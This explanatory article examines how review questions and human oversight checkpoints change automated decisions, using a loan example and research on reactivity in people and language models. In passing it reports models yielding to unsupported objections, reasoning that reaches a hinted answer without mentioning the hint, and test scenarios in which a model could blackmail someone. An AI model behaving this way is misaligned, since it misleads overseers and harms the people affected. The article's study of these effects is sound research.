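# How questions and human oversight change the outcomes of automated decisions

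## How can a question change the decision it is meant to inform?

Many automated systems pause before a decision takes effect and send a question about it to a person or an AI model. The person approves or corrects the proposed decision, while the model checks another model's output or its own. Designers add these pauses to catch mistakes and to keep people in charge of decisions with serious consequences. But asking the question can also change the decision for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answer. People may look at a file differently once someone has asked them about it, and an AI model computes its next output from text that now includes the question. Psychologists and medical researchers have studied such effects in people for decades, but comparable experiments on AI models are much newer.

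A lender might use an AI model to decide applications for small loans. The model returns "approve" or "refuse" for each application, and most of these decisions take effect immediately. On some applications, the system pauses and asks a loan officer or a second AI model, "The system proposes to refuse this applicant. Do you agree?" Real systems come close to this. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes a tool for small-business loans that accepts a language model's decision when two measures of the model's uncertainty fall below set thresholds, and sends every other case to human experts. The credit-risk system in *CredWise* (2026) only prepares evidence, and a person makes every final lending decision.

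European law gives lenders a reason to build in such pauses. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. One of its examples, which the EU's Court of Justice quotes in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), is the refusal of an online credit application "without any human intervention". The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them in use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, this requirement takes effect for a first group of systems on 2 December 2027.

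A *checkpoint* is a point where an automated workflow stops for a question, a review or an approval. A design has a *human in the loop* if a person must review, approve or correct the decision before it takes effect. The lender's checkpoint has one when the question goes to the loan officer, but not when it goes only to a second AI model. *Reactivity* is a change in a decision or state caused by asking about it or observing it. The *informational effect* is the part of a change that comes from new information in the question or its answer. If the officer notices that a payslip is missing, adds it to the file and approves the loan because of it, the approval is an informational effect. A refusal is reactivity if the officer was asked "do you agree?" halfway through the file and would have approved the applicant after reading the same file without the question.

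### Interruption, wording and information

A question interrupts the work, its wording may direct attention to something or suggest doubt, and it may supply information. Designers usually intend only to supply information, but the other two effects come with it. For example, a lender could write "please confirm or revise this decision", which does little more than interrupt. It could write "are you sure this applicant cannot repay?", which hints at a mistake and where to look for it. Or it could write that the applicant's employer has now confirmed a higher salary, which supplies information.

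Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested how a neutral request to reconsider, an unsupported objection and evidence each affect an audit estimate. Twelve model settings, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude 5.5, played a senior associate estimating a balance in a company's accounts. Management had recorded a low figure, and the audit team expected a higher one. After the first estimate, a neutral message thanked the model and asked it to confirm or revise, which barely moved the estimate in ten of the twelve settings. Another message reported that the engagement partner, the auditor in charge, thought the estimate was too high or too low, and stated that no further information came with the objection. This shifted the average estimate significantly in nine settings. Wang also ran the first step with and without three documents that supported management's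 explanation. In ten settings, the documents moved the estimate towards management's figure by between 20 and 70 percent of the gap. Because the documents came with the original file and not after the first estimate, the size of their effect cannot be compared too closely with that of the messages. Still, an unsupported objection moved these models' estimates a good deal more than a neutral request to reconsider.

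Wording and information are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. A partner who disagrees without giving a reason provides no evidence about the balance, but a sensible junior might guess that the partner has seen something. The models' outputs fit that reading in one respect. An equally unsupported objection from a reviewer at another firm shifted the average in seven settings, but most of the models never lowered their estimate when the client's own finance chief, who had a stake in the result, called it too high. Wang does not try to explain the difference. The lender's checkpoint is ambiguous in the same way. If the system pauses only on doubtful applications, an officer who knows this gets a little real information from the pause and may respond to it by reading more carefully. Pausing on some applications at random would remove the hint.

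A lender that consults a second AI model has to decide what to show it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reports an experiment on messages that one model passes to another. The experiment changed the final answer line and one sentence stating the conclusion, and left the rest of the reasoning as it was. In four of the nine combinations tested, this significantly affected the receiving model's answer. A second model that is shown the word "refuse" before the application is therefore a weaker check than it appears to be.

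A pause can help a great deal when it supplies information the system lacks. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested AI agents on long website tasks while a simulated user sent them further messages. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about 5 percent of tasks with no such interruption and 42 percent after three. Some of that gain was built into the experiment, because each message contained details the task required. Still, this is the situation designers have in mind when they add a checkpoint, since a person who knows something the system does not can pass it on during the pause.

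### Automation bias and anchoring

A checkpoint can also fail by changing too little. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Researchers call the first an error of commission, as when the officer confirms a refusal based on a misread income figure, and the second an error of omission, as when the officer overlooks a forged payslip because no warning appeared. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), who define the bias as over-reliance on AI outputs, point out that the AI Act mentions it explicitly and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of it.

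*Anchoring* happens when the first figure or answer a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it. For example, a credit officer who would have set a limit of 12,000 euros unprompted might settle on 9,000 after seeing the system's proposal of 8,000. Asking "do you agree?" can lead to both anchoring and over-reliance on the machine, because the officer sees the machine's answer first. But anchoring can also affect a careful reviewer who checks every line, and the figure need not come from a machine.

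### What older research on people found

One question can change the answer to another. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes a Gallup poll from September 1997 that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half the respondents were asked about Clinton first, and the other half about Gore first. The poll gave them no new information about either man, but Clinton's rating was 50 percent when he came first and 57 percent when he came second. Gore's was 68 percent when he came first and 60 percent when he came second.

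The best-known claim here is the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behaviour because they know someone is studying them. It is named after the Western Electric factory at Hawthorne, near Chicago, where the output of a group of workers rose between 1924 and 1933 under intensive supervision by managers. The original studies are poor evidence for the effect because they had no control group, as *Healthcare Utilization Unchanged in the Control Arm of a Randomized Clinical Trial* notes, and managers changed other things at the same time.

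*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 later studies that set out to measure the effect, nearly all in health research. Twelve found some statistically significant effect. Pooling the 14 studies with yes-or-no outcomes gave an odds ratio of 1.17, where 1 means no difference. The five randomised trials in that pool, which best rule out other explanations, had a combined odds ratio of 1.06, with a confidence interval that includes 1.

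The more striking results come from studies with weaker designs. Clinicians in intensive care used hand rub on 29 percent of the occasions that called for it when they were observed covertly and on 45 percent when the hospital had announced the observation, but the observers' procedures differed between the two periods. In another study, patients' ratings of outpatient care rose by 13 percent with a researcher in the room and returned to normal within 10 to 15 consultations. McCambridge and colleagues conclude that "there is no single Hawthorne effect" and advise against using the term without qualification. Observation seems to change what people do in some settings, but the size of the effect depends on the task, and there is no general figure that a lender could use.

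The question-behaviour effect is closer to the checkpoint. Asking people about a behaviour, such as whether they intend to go for a health check, changes how many of them then do it. The estimates have shrunk as the studies have improved. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 published tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, looked only at randomised trials with health-related outcomes and found an effect of 0.06 across 43 trials and about 104,000 people. They also found signs that studies without an effect had gone unpublished.

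The most informative comparison in the reviewers' data is between the 37 trials without a protocol registered in advance, which averaged an effect of 0.09, and the six with one, which averaged −0.02, or no effect. However, the 22 trials that the reviewers judged least open to bias still showed a small effect of 0.07. Together, these results suggest that asking a question sometimes changes behaviour by an amount too small to notice in any one person, and that the average effect for health questions may be zero.

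Studies of measuring devices also bear on the difference between asking people something and giving them information. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* lists pedometers among the most convincing examples of people reacting to measurement, particularly when wearers can see their step count. A visible count gives wearers information, so part of the effect may come from that information rather than from being measured. Two field experiments in *No evidence of reactivity in accelerometry‐based measurement of physical activity and sleep* found that wearing an activity tracker changed neither exercise nor sleep.

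Many checkpoints include a question about how sure the reviewer is, and psychologists have tested whether such a question affects the judgement it is about. Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, gave 102 people a series of visual reasoning puzzles, each followed by a rating question. One group rated how confident they were in their answer, another rated how confident they were that two coloured squares matched, and a control group rated how closely the squares matched. Average scores did not differ between the groups. But people who had predicted a high score for themselves did better if their rating question used the word "confident", even when it referred only to the squares. In a second experiment, the confidence question lowered the scores of people who had predicted a low score.

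This is the clearest example in people of a question's wording having an effect without giving them new information, but the evidence is fragile because the key results were only just significant. The effect seemed to disappear when the question asked "how likely" instead of "how confident", but the difference between the two wordings was not significant.

The timing of the question also matters. In later experiments, reported in *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, Double and Birney (2024) asked students which of two squares held more dots. Students were right 79.2 percent of the time when they only chose a side, and 71.3 percent when they had to choose and state their certainty in the same response ("definitely left", "maybe left"). When they chose first and rated their confidence afterwards, accuracy was 79.8 percent, about the same as when they gave no rating.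 A three-year study of schoolchildren, *Do Confidence Ratings Reactively Modify Children's Academic Assessment Performance?*, likewise found that confidence ratings had no effect on test results.

Double, Pinkus and colleagues (2026), in *Rating our certainty*, found that confidence ratings made people's liking or disliking of paintings more extreme, but made their estimates of the paintings' age less extreme. Confidence ratings seem to change people's judgments in some conditions, but nobody can yet predict the direction of the change.

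### Why a language model can react

A language model is autoregressive, which Kang describes as defining a probability distribution over the next token (a word or part of a word) given the preceding text. If a workflow adds a question to the conversation, the question and any reply become part of that preceding text. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answer to a query alone with its answer to the same query after other text has accumulated. The added text in the experiments included debates and long political readings, so the reported shifts mix reactivity with the effect of arguments. The mechanism is the same whether the added text is three words or eighty thousand. A fixed scoring rule does not take the question as an input. If the lender approved everyone whose repayments take up less than 35 percent of income,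 it could ask the question a hundred times and get the same result, unless someone corrected the income or repayment figure.

A question can change a model's internal activity without necessarily changing its decision. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) measured the internal activity of eight small and medium-sized models along directions associated with states such as interest and focus. Asking a model to rate its own state shifted this measure by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point in the conversation without the question. An unrelated question about the length of the model's previous response shifted it just as far. These shifts were in internal activity, not in decisions. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking models for their confidence left their accuracy unchanged on eight tasks, with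 only modest shifts in the underlying probabilities of some of them. A question also needs to stay in the conversation to affect later turns. Martorell and Bianchi never added their question or its answer to the main conversation, so later turns contained neither. A lender could likewise keep its question out of the main conversation by asking it in a copy.

### A changed decision and a better one

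Reactivity can improve or worsen performance. The students who had to judge dots and certainty together did worse, while some of the confident puzzle-solvers did better. Other outcomes, such as how much someone likes a painting, have no right answer to compare with. Wang's audit cases also define no correct balance, so that experiment measures how far estimates move but not whether they become more accurate. Showing that a decision improved requires evidence beyond the fact that it changed. Averages can also mislead, because a question that helps some reviewers and harms others may leave the overall score unchanged.

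If the lender finds that its officers overturn one refusal in six after a pause, and that those refusals would have stood without the pause, it knows that the checkpoint changes decisions. To find out whether the checkpoint improves them, the lender has to know which applicants would repay a loan. It will eventually learn this about the applicants its officers approved, but not about those it still turned away.

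## How can we tell whether the question changed the decision?

A decision that changes after a question might have changed anyway, so testing the question's effect requires a comparison with what happens when nobody asks it. A *matched control* reruns the same case without the question under study and keeps everything else the same. This is easy to do with an AI model, because a program can restore the conversation to the point before the question and continue without it. A loan officer can't forget a file after reading it, so experiments on people usually compare randomly divided groups of people or cases.

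### Four versions of the same workflow

A single control group cannot separate the effects of the interruption, the question and the information in the answer. Suppose the lender's workflow pauses halfway through an application and shows the decision-maker, an officer or an AI model, the question "Is the applicant's stated income correct?" The full version then shows the employer's answer. The lender can randomly assign applications to four versions, or arms. The refusal figures below are invented.

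| Arm | What the decision-maker sees | Refusals per 1,000 | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | The application, with no pause | 300 | |
| Irrelevant question | A pause and a question of similar length about something else, such as whether the page displays properly | 310 | +10 (interruption) |
| Question only | The income question, with no answer | 340 | +30 (asking) |
| Question and answer | The income question and the employer's figure | 290 | −50 (information) |

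The three changes add up to the checkpoint's total effect of ten fewer refusals. In this example, asking raises the number of refusals and the answers lower it by more. A lender that compared only the full checkpoint with no checkpoint would see just the total and might conclude that the pause does very little.

An irrelevant question is an important control that is easy to leave out. Martorell and Bianchi found that asking about a model's state shifted the model's internal activity, but an unrelated question also caused that shift. Without the unrelated question, they could have attributed the shift to the content of their question about the model's state.

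*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment close to the question-only arm. Participants made a financial choice, rated their confidence, and then saw either an AI's advice or the message "No advice available" before confirming or changing their choice. One group got this message on two of its first six tasks, while the other got advice on every task. The researchers then measured how readily both groups accepted advice on two further tasks.

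That design points to two ways the split can fail. An empty reply may itself be informative, because an officer might think the employer refused to confirm the salary. It may also affect how the officer handles the next application, so if officers work in all four arms, effects from one arm can carry over into another. The lender could keep each officer in a single arm, but it would then need many officers, because with only a few, a difference between arms might just reflect how strict the officers in each arm are.

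Another problem is that the question's wording may hint at a mistake. The comparison with an irrelevant question then includes the response to that hint in the effect of asking, which overstates reactivity if the hint is a real clue.

The last row also measures the effect of the employer's figure for someone who has just been asked about income. The figure might have less effect if it were in the file but no one had asked the question. To check, the lender would need a fifth arm with the figure and no question. If the figure cut refusals by 50 after the question but by only 20 without it, the other 30 would come from the combination, and assigning them to either the question or the figure would be arbitrary.

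### Is a four-point difference real?

The no-question and question-only arms differ by 40 refusals in 1,000, or 4 percentage points. If each arm has its own 1,000 applications, the standard error (the typical size of the error that chance puts into the estimate) is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021,

or about 2.1 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from just below zero to about 8 points. The result is inconclusive. The question may have raised refusals a good deal or not at all.

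An AI model can decide the same 1,000 applications both ways. Suppose that adding the question switches 60 applications from approval to refusal and 20 from refusal to approval. The totals are still 300 and 340, but the standard error now depends mainly on the 80 applications that switched:

√(60 + 20 − (60 − 20)² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.009.

The standard error is about 0.9 points, and the interval runs from 2.3 to 5.7 points. The same 4-point gap is now clear evidence that refusals rose. Replaying cases helps this much only because most applications get the same decision both times. If 240 applications had switched to refusal and 200 had switched away from it, the gap would still be 4 points, but the standard error would be 2.1 points again.

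The replay also shows that 80 applicants got a different decision, twice the net change. If 60 had switched in each direction, 120 people would have had a different outcome, but the refusal rate would have stayed the same. A lender that tracks only its refusal rate would miss these changes, so it should count the switches in each direction.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology professionals each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, a threshold used for DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, a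 net loss of nine correct answers. Yet the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI than without it.

The experiment had no second unaided round, so nobody knows how many experts' estimates would have crossed the threshold on a second look without the AI. Estimates near 25 percent could easily have crossed it.

### Rerunning an AI model

Language models have the same problem, but it is easier to measure. They usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so two runs of the same application can end differently even without a question. The lender therefore needs a second run without the question as a baseline. If 15 applications switch to refusal between the two runs without the question and 15 switch away from it, the lender should compare its 80 flips with 30, not zero. Tests of whether "are you sure?" changes a model's answer, such as the SycoLens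 instrument, need the same baseline.

Subtracting 30 from 80 does not show which 50 applicants the question affected, because a model that samples at random can refuse an application on one run and approve it on the next. The question's effect on an applicant is the change in the probability of refusal. To estimate it, the lender has to run the application many times with the question and many times without it. If the model refuses in 30 of 100 runs without the question and in 55 of 100 with it, the estimated effect is 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7.

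*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case for this approach. It argues that one sample of the reasoning a model writes before it answers is not enough to tell what caused the answer. The researchers keep the text up to a chosen sentence, discard the rest, and have the model continue from there repeatedly, 100 times per sentence in the main experiments. The sentence had an effect if the distribution of answers changes when something else replaces it.

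The lender can test a checkpoint in the same way. It saves the state of the workflow just before the question, makes copies, and lets half of them continue with the question and half without, so that everything before that point is identical. If the model only reads and writes text, the saved state is the conversation so far. If it is an agent that can edit records or send emails, the saved state also has to include those records and emails, or the first run will change what the second one finds.

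The branch has to come before the question, because deleting the question afterwards may not undo its effect. Macar and colleagues tested something similar with hints. They asked a DeepSeek reasoning model each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain wrong answer, and 100 times without. They kept 40 problems on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. For each problem, they took one piece of reasoning that had reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, cut it off after each sentence in turn, and pasted each shortened version into a prompt without the hint. The more of this reasoning the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer, even without the hint. The rise was usually gradual.

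Cases selected because their answers changed may have changed by chance. If a model has a 50 percent chance of giving an answer in both conditions, 100 runs of each will show a rise of about 10 points or more in roughly 8 percent of comparisons. Macar and colleagues rightly ran the model again after choosing their 40 problems. A lender that looks for the applications its question affected most should likewise measure the effect again on new runs.

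As a shortcut, researchers sometimes write text into the model's reasoning themselves, such as a sentence expressing doubt. Macar and colleagues compared handwritten sentences with ones of the same meaning that the model had produced on its own at the same point. In scenarios where a model could blackmail someone, the handwritten sentences barely changed how often it did so, while the model's own sentences had much larger effects. The model often ignored or quickly overrode text that did not fit. This is a reason to be careful with experiments that fake the model's reply to the question. It is not an objection to the four arms, because a question from a user is normal input.

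The main drawback is the amount of computation. Running 1,000 applications 100 times in each of four arms takes 400,000 runs. A lender that only wants the average effect is better off using many applications with a few runs each. It can save the heavy resampling for decisions it needs to understand individually.

### How far people move towards advice

Decisions on a scale, such as a credit limit, allow a finer measure than counting flips, because a person can move part of the way. *Weight of advice* is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way):

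weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20 percent tumour cells, sees an AI's estimate of 60 percent and settles on 32 percent, they have moved 12 of the 40 points, so the weight of advice is 12 / 40 = 0.3. This is fairly typical. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32 percent of the way toward the advice when the description of the advisor suggested poor advice, 37 percent when it was neutral, and 48 percent when it suggested good advice.

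The formula can't be used when the advice equals the first estimate, because it would divide by zero. Those cases are excluded, although the advice may still have made the person more confident. The weight can also fall below 0 or above 1. A pathologist who goes from 20 to 16 after seeing 60 has a weight of −0.1, and one who goes from 20 to 70 after the same advice has a weight of 1.25. When the first estimate is close to the advice, even a small revision can produce an extreme weight. Someone who starts at 58, sees 60 and ends at 64 gets a weight of 3.

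Researchers often set negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can distort the average. They instead divided the distance moved by that distance plus the distance remaining to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, and it is also 0.3 for the first example. But this version ignores direction, so the pathologist who moved away from the advice, from 20 to 16, gets a positive weight of 0.08. An average can also mislead, because a mean of 0.3 could come from ten people who each moved 30 percent of the way, or from three who adopted the advice completely and seven who ignored it.

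Rosbach and colleagues found an average of 0.51 on their version of the measure and describe this as a moderate anchoring effect. That label is open to question. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, argues that moving towards advice is not a bias if there is good reason to think the advice is informative. Collins was discussing a different experiment, in which the researchers told participants that an AI was 85 percent accurate. But the objection applies to any weight of advice taken alone, because the number combines the effect of the information in the advice with whatever pull a figure has just by being shown.

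An uninformative figure can help separate a number's influence from the information it carries. Collins recounts an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25 percent, and those who saw 65 estimated 45 percent. The participants had no reason to think the wheel's number was related to the answer, so information does not explain the difference. A lender could run a similar test on old applications by showing some of its officers a credit limit that they know to be random. This group would serve as a control for the effect of advice, as the irrelevant question does for the effect of asking.

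### Whether people follow the right advice

Weight of advice does not measure whether the person was right to change their judgement. For decisions that can be right or wrong, researchers sort cases by whether the first judgement, the advice and the final decision were correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that only cases where the first judgement and the advice differ are informative about reliance. If the officer already favoured refusal and the system also recommended it, a final refusal does not show that the officer relied on the advice.

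For example, an auditor might check 1,000 old applications against the lender's written rules. The officer's first judgement was right on 800 of them, and the AI's advice was wrong on 100 of those 800. The officer switched to the wrong answer in 30 of these 100 cases, or 30 percent. The officer's first judgement was wrong on the other 200 applications, and the AI's advice was right on 120 of those. The officer switched to the right answer in 60 of these 120 cases, or 50 percent.

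Researchers call the share of right answers that people keep after wrong advice *relative self-reliance* (0.7 here) and the share of mistakes they correct after right advice *relative AI reliance* (0.5 here). Both matter because improving one can easily worsen the other. In the experiment that Collins discusses, when people followed wrong predictions less often in a condition, they also followed right predictions less often, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

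Published rates are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. The 30 overturned judgements are 30 percent of the cases in which the officer was initially right and the advice was wrong, 14 percent of the 220 disagreements, and 3 percent of all applications. The 7 percent rate of automation bias that Rosbach and colleagues report is also a share of all cases, 38 of 560 aided estimates. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found no agreement on which measures to use. Its appendix calculates over-reliance as a share of all disagreements. It also swaps the numerator and denominator in the formula for weight of advice, which would turn 0.3 into 3.3.

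### When the first judgement is part of the problem

Weight of advice, relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance all require people to make a judgement before they see the advice. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decided, saw the advice and decided again. The first judgement also lets researchers calculate how well someone could do by combining their own information with the AI's in the best possible way, as Guo, Wu and colleagues explain in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024).

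But asking for a first judgement is itself a question, and the procedure often adds more. In the experiments in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), participants predicted, for example, whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year and rated their confidence. They then read the AI's advice, picked out the features it had highlighted to show that they had paid attention, and gave a new prediction and confidence rating. A loan officer who glances at a proposal and clicks "agree" does none of this, so a measure of reliance that is accurate for the participants may be wrong for the officer.

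*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) found that forming an estimate before seeing advice affects the final answer. In all five studies, people who saw the advice first ended up close to it less often than people who made their own estimate first, because they adjusted away from it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, those who made their own estimate first were also more accurate, although both groups did better than people with no advice.

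Some measures, such as the older definition of over-reliance, avoid the problem because they don't require a first judgement. That definition counts every case in which a person's final decision matches wrong advice, including cases in which the person would have made the same mistake without the advice.

The Solomon four-group design measures the effect of the first judgement instead of avoiding it. Solomon devised it for experiments in which a test before a treatment might change how people respond to the treatment. Researchers randomly decide who takes the pretest and, separately, who gets the treatment, then measure everyone at the end. In the lender's case, the pretest is the officer's first judgement and the treatment is the AI's proposal. One group makes a first judgement and then sees the proposal, another only sees the proposal, a third only makes a first judgement, and the last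 does neither. All four groups then make a final decision.

If the first opinion has no effect, the proposal should shift final decisions equally whether or not officers gave one. A Norwegian study by Kvalem and colleagues shows what a failure looks like. It tested whether training school pupils to teach sex education affected their own condom use, and McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011), in *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*, give the results after six months:

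| | Trained | Not trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire beforehand | 70% | 51% | +19 points |
| No questionnaire | 43% | 52% | −9 points |

The training appeared to work only for pupils who had filled in the questionnaire, so an ordinary trial, in which everyone fills it in, would have found that the training worked. The researchers' explanation was that the questionnaire had made pupils reflect on their behaviour. But the group given training without the questionnaire had only 49 pupils, dropout rates seem to have differed between groups, and the pattern was weaker and no longer significant after 12 months. This was also the only one of the ten studies in the review to report such an interaction for behaviour. In another, on cancer screening, the intervention appeared to work better without the earlier interview, though the difference was not significant. McCambridge and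 colleagues conclude that there were too few good studies to settle the matter.

One reason is that the design needs a lot of people. It compares two differences, which doubles the standard error of a simple comparison between two halves of the same sample, so researchers need four times as many people to detect an effect of the same size. *Sports App Involvement and Core Literacy in Physical Education and Health* (2026) reports a Solomon experiment that ended with 107 participants, between 25 and 29 in each group. Using final scores alone, an interaction would have to reach about three quarters of a standard deviation to be distinguishable from chance. The largest estimate above for the average effect of asking people about their behaviour is 0.24 standard deviations. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* recommends the design only when several warning signs suggest a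 serious problem. Its alternative is a large randomised trial with no measurement at the start.

The lender could combine the two methods. Suppose that officers who see no proposal and give no first estimate set an average limit of 12,000 euros on a batch of applications. Other officers, chosen at random, see a proposal of 8,000 and set an average of 10,800. They have moved 1,200 of the 4,000 euros towards the proposal, so the group's weight of advice is 0.3, measured without asking anyone for a first estimate. If officers who give a first estimate before seeing the proposal set an average of 11,200, their weight is 0.2, which suggests that committing to a figure made them less willing to change it. This method gives only group averages, so the lender would not learn which officers changed their decisions.

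### Running the system silently

Hospitals often test AI systems before anyone acts on their output. In a *silent trial*, the system processes real cases as they arrive but does not affect what happens to them. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) describes one at GOSH, a children's hospital in London. A model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024, and the hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them. The researchers could compare each prediction with an actual stay that the prediction had not influenced.

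A silent trial would give the lender the no-question arm. Officers would decide as usual while the system recorded what it would have proposed and when it would have paused. The lender would learn how often officers and the system disagree, and would have the officers' first judgements without having to ask for them separately.

A silent trial cannot measure how people react to a system, because they never see its output. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) notes that silent use can test a system's accuracy and reliability but cannot directly show whether clinical decisions change. Counting disagreements does not help either. If the system would have contradicted officers on 220 applications, they might have changed their decisions on all of them or on none. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) reports that a review by Tikhomirov and colleagues found inconsistent terminology and no formal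 guidance for these trials. A project called CANAIRI is now writing guidance, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

To find out how the proposal affects decisions, the lender has to start showing it, preferably for a random half of applications so the other half continues as a control. Researchers have run randomised trials of this kind in courts.

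## Does asking a person for an interim opinion change the final decision?

An *interim judgement* is an opinion requested before the final decision, for example by asking "Do you agree with the AI?" A lender might ask its officers for one to make them think about the system's proposal before they act on it. Experiments on people suggest that asking can shift the final decision by a few percentage points, but the experiment most similar to the lender's case is too small to be conclusive.

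Humr and Canan (2024), in *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, tested this online with 192 people, 149 from the crowdworking site MTurk and 43 from a graduate school for military officers. Participants played imagery analysts. A simulated AI had marked and counted the objects in each of 21 ambiguous images. One group had to agree or disagree with the AI's advice, while the other only had to acknowledge it. Both groups then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to delegate the decision to the AI. They had a fixed time for this, between 5 and 35 seconds, and could not move on sooner. Humr and Canan counted a rating of 75 or more as a decision to delegate.

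When people had five seconds, 70.97 percent of those who gave an opinion agreed with the AI, and 59.66 percent of these then delegated. The other 29.03 percent disagreed, and 13.89 percent of them delegated anyway. The group's overall rate was therefore

0.7097 × 0.5966 + 0.2903 × 0.1389 = 0.4637,

or 46.4 percent, compared with 41.2 percent in the group that gave no opinion. The other intervals show smaller gaps (calculated here before rounding):

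| Time to decide | Agreed with the AI | Delegated after an opinion | Delegated without one | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 71% | 46.4% | 41.2% | +5.2 |
| 10 s | 85% | 63.4% | 61.0% | +2.5 |
| 15 s | 62% | 46.5% | 45.6% | +1.0 |
| 20 s | 68% | 48.8% | 49.3% | −0.5 |
| 25 s | 86% | 66.0% | 61.8% | +4.2 |
| 30 s | 83% | 62.1% | 59.4% | +2.7 |
| 35 s | 79% | 55.8% | 52.6% | +3.2 |

Humr and Canan conclude that giving an opinion consistently bolstered trust in the AI, but they report no significance tests. Their percentages fit about 250 to 280 ratings per group at each interval. The largest gap between the groups is at five seconds, where the percentages match 115 of 248 ratings and 112 of 272. That gap has a standard error of about 4.4 points and a 95 percent confidence interval of about −3 to +14 points, which includes zero. The other six gaps are no clearer. The average gap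 is 2.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.6 if every rating is independent.

Each person gave several ratings at each interval, so the ratings are not independent and the real uncertainty is probably larger. This also makes the gap's consistent direction in six of the seven intervals weaker evidence that the question had an effect. If the first group happened to include a few more trusting people, it would delegate more at most intervals even if the question had no effect. The size of the gap also depends on the cut-off, since Humr and Canan found larger gaps when they counted ratings above 50 or 60 as delegation.

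More delegation would not have been an improvement here, because the simulated AI was right only 48 percent of the time. Participants did not know this, and those who gave an opinion agreed with the AI about three quarters of the time.

### The law of total probability

Humr and Canan describe their gaps as violations of the law of total probability. This law states that the probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the separate ways it can happen:

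P(delegate) = P(agree) × P(delegate if agree) + P(disagree) × P(delegate if disagree)

The law always holds within the group that gave opinions, because the calculation above is another way of dividing 115 by 248. The apparent violation comes from taking the right-hand side from that group and the left-hand side from the group that gave no opinions. The two sides must match only if people in the second group silently form the same opinions, in the same proportions, and act on them in the same way.

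A violation in this sense is a difference between two groups, and it is evidence of reactivity if it is larger than chance would produce. Psychologists who use quantum models call it an *interference effect*. Any ordinary explanation of why a question affects people also predicts such a difference, so the name can make the result sound more exotic than it is.

### Categorising a face before acting

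Experiments with faces provide better evidence for the effect. In a task that Townsend and colleagues introduced in 2000, people see a face, label it a "good guy" or a "bad guy", and then choose to attack or withdraw. On other trials they only choose the action. *Interference effects of categorization on decision making* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2016) reports that 25 percent of Townsend's 138 participants attacked at significantly different rates on the two kinds of trial. Chance alone would produce about 5 percent at the usual significance threshold.

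*Applying Quantum Principles to Psychology* (2014) describes a 2009 experiment with 26 people. When a face usually belonged to the bad group, people attacked 62 percent of the time if they only chose an action, 56 percent if they labelled the face first, and 61 percent if that label was "bad". If people who only chose an action had silently labelled the face, and those labels had their usual effect, their attack rate would be an average of the rates after "good" and "bad" labels, so it couldn't exceed 61 percent. But a one-point difference is weak evidence against silent labelling. In Wang and Busemeyer's larger experiments, the attack rate without labelling was either about equal to the rate after a "bad" label or clearly below it.

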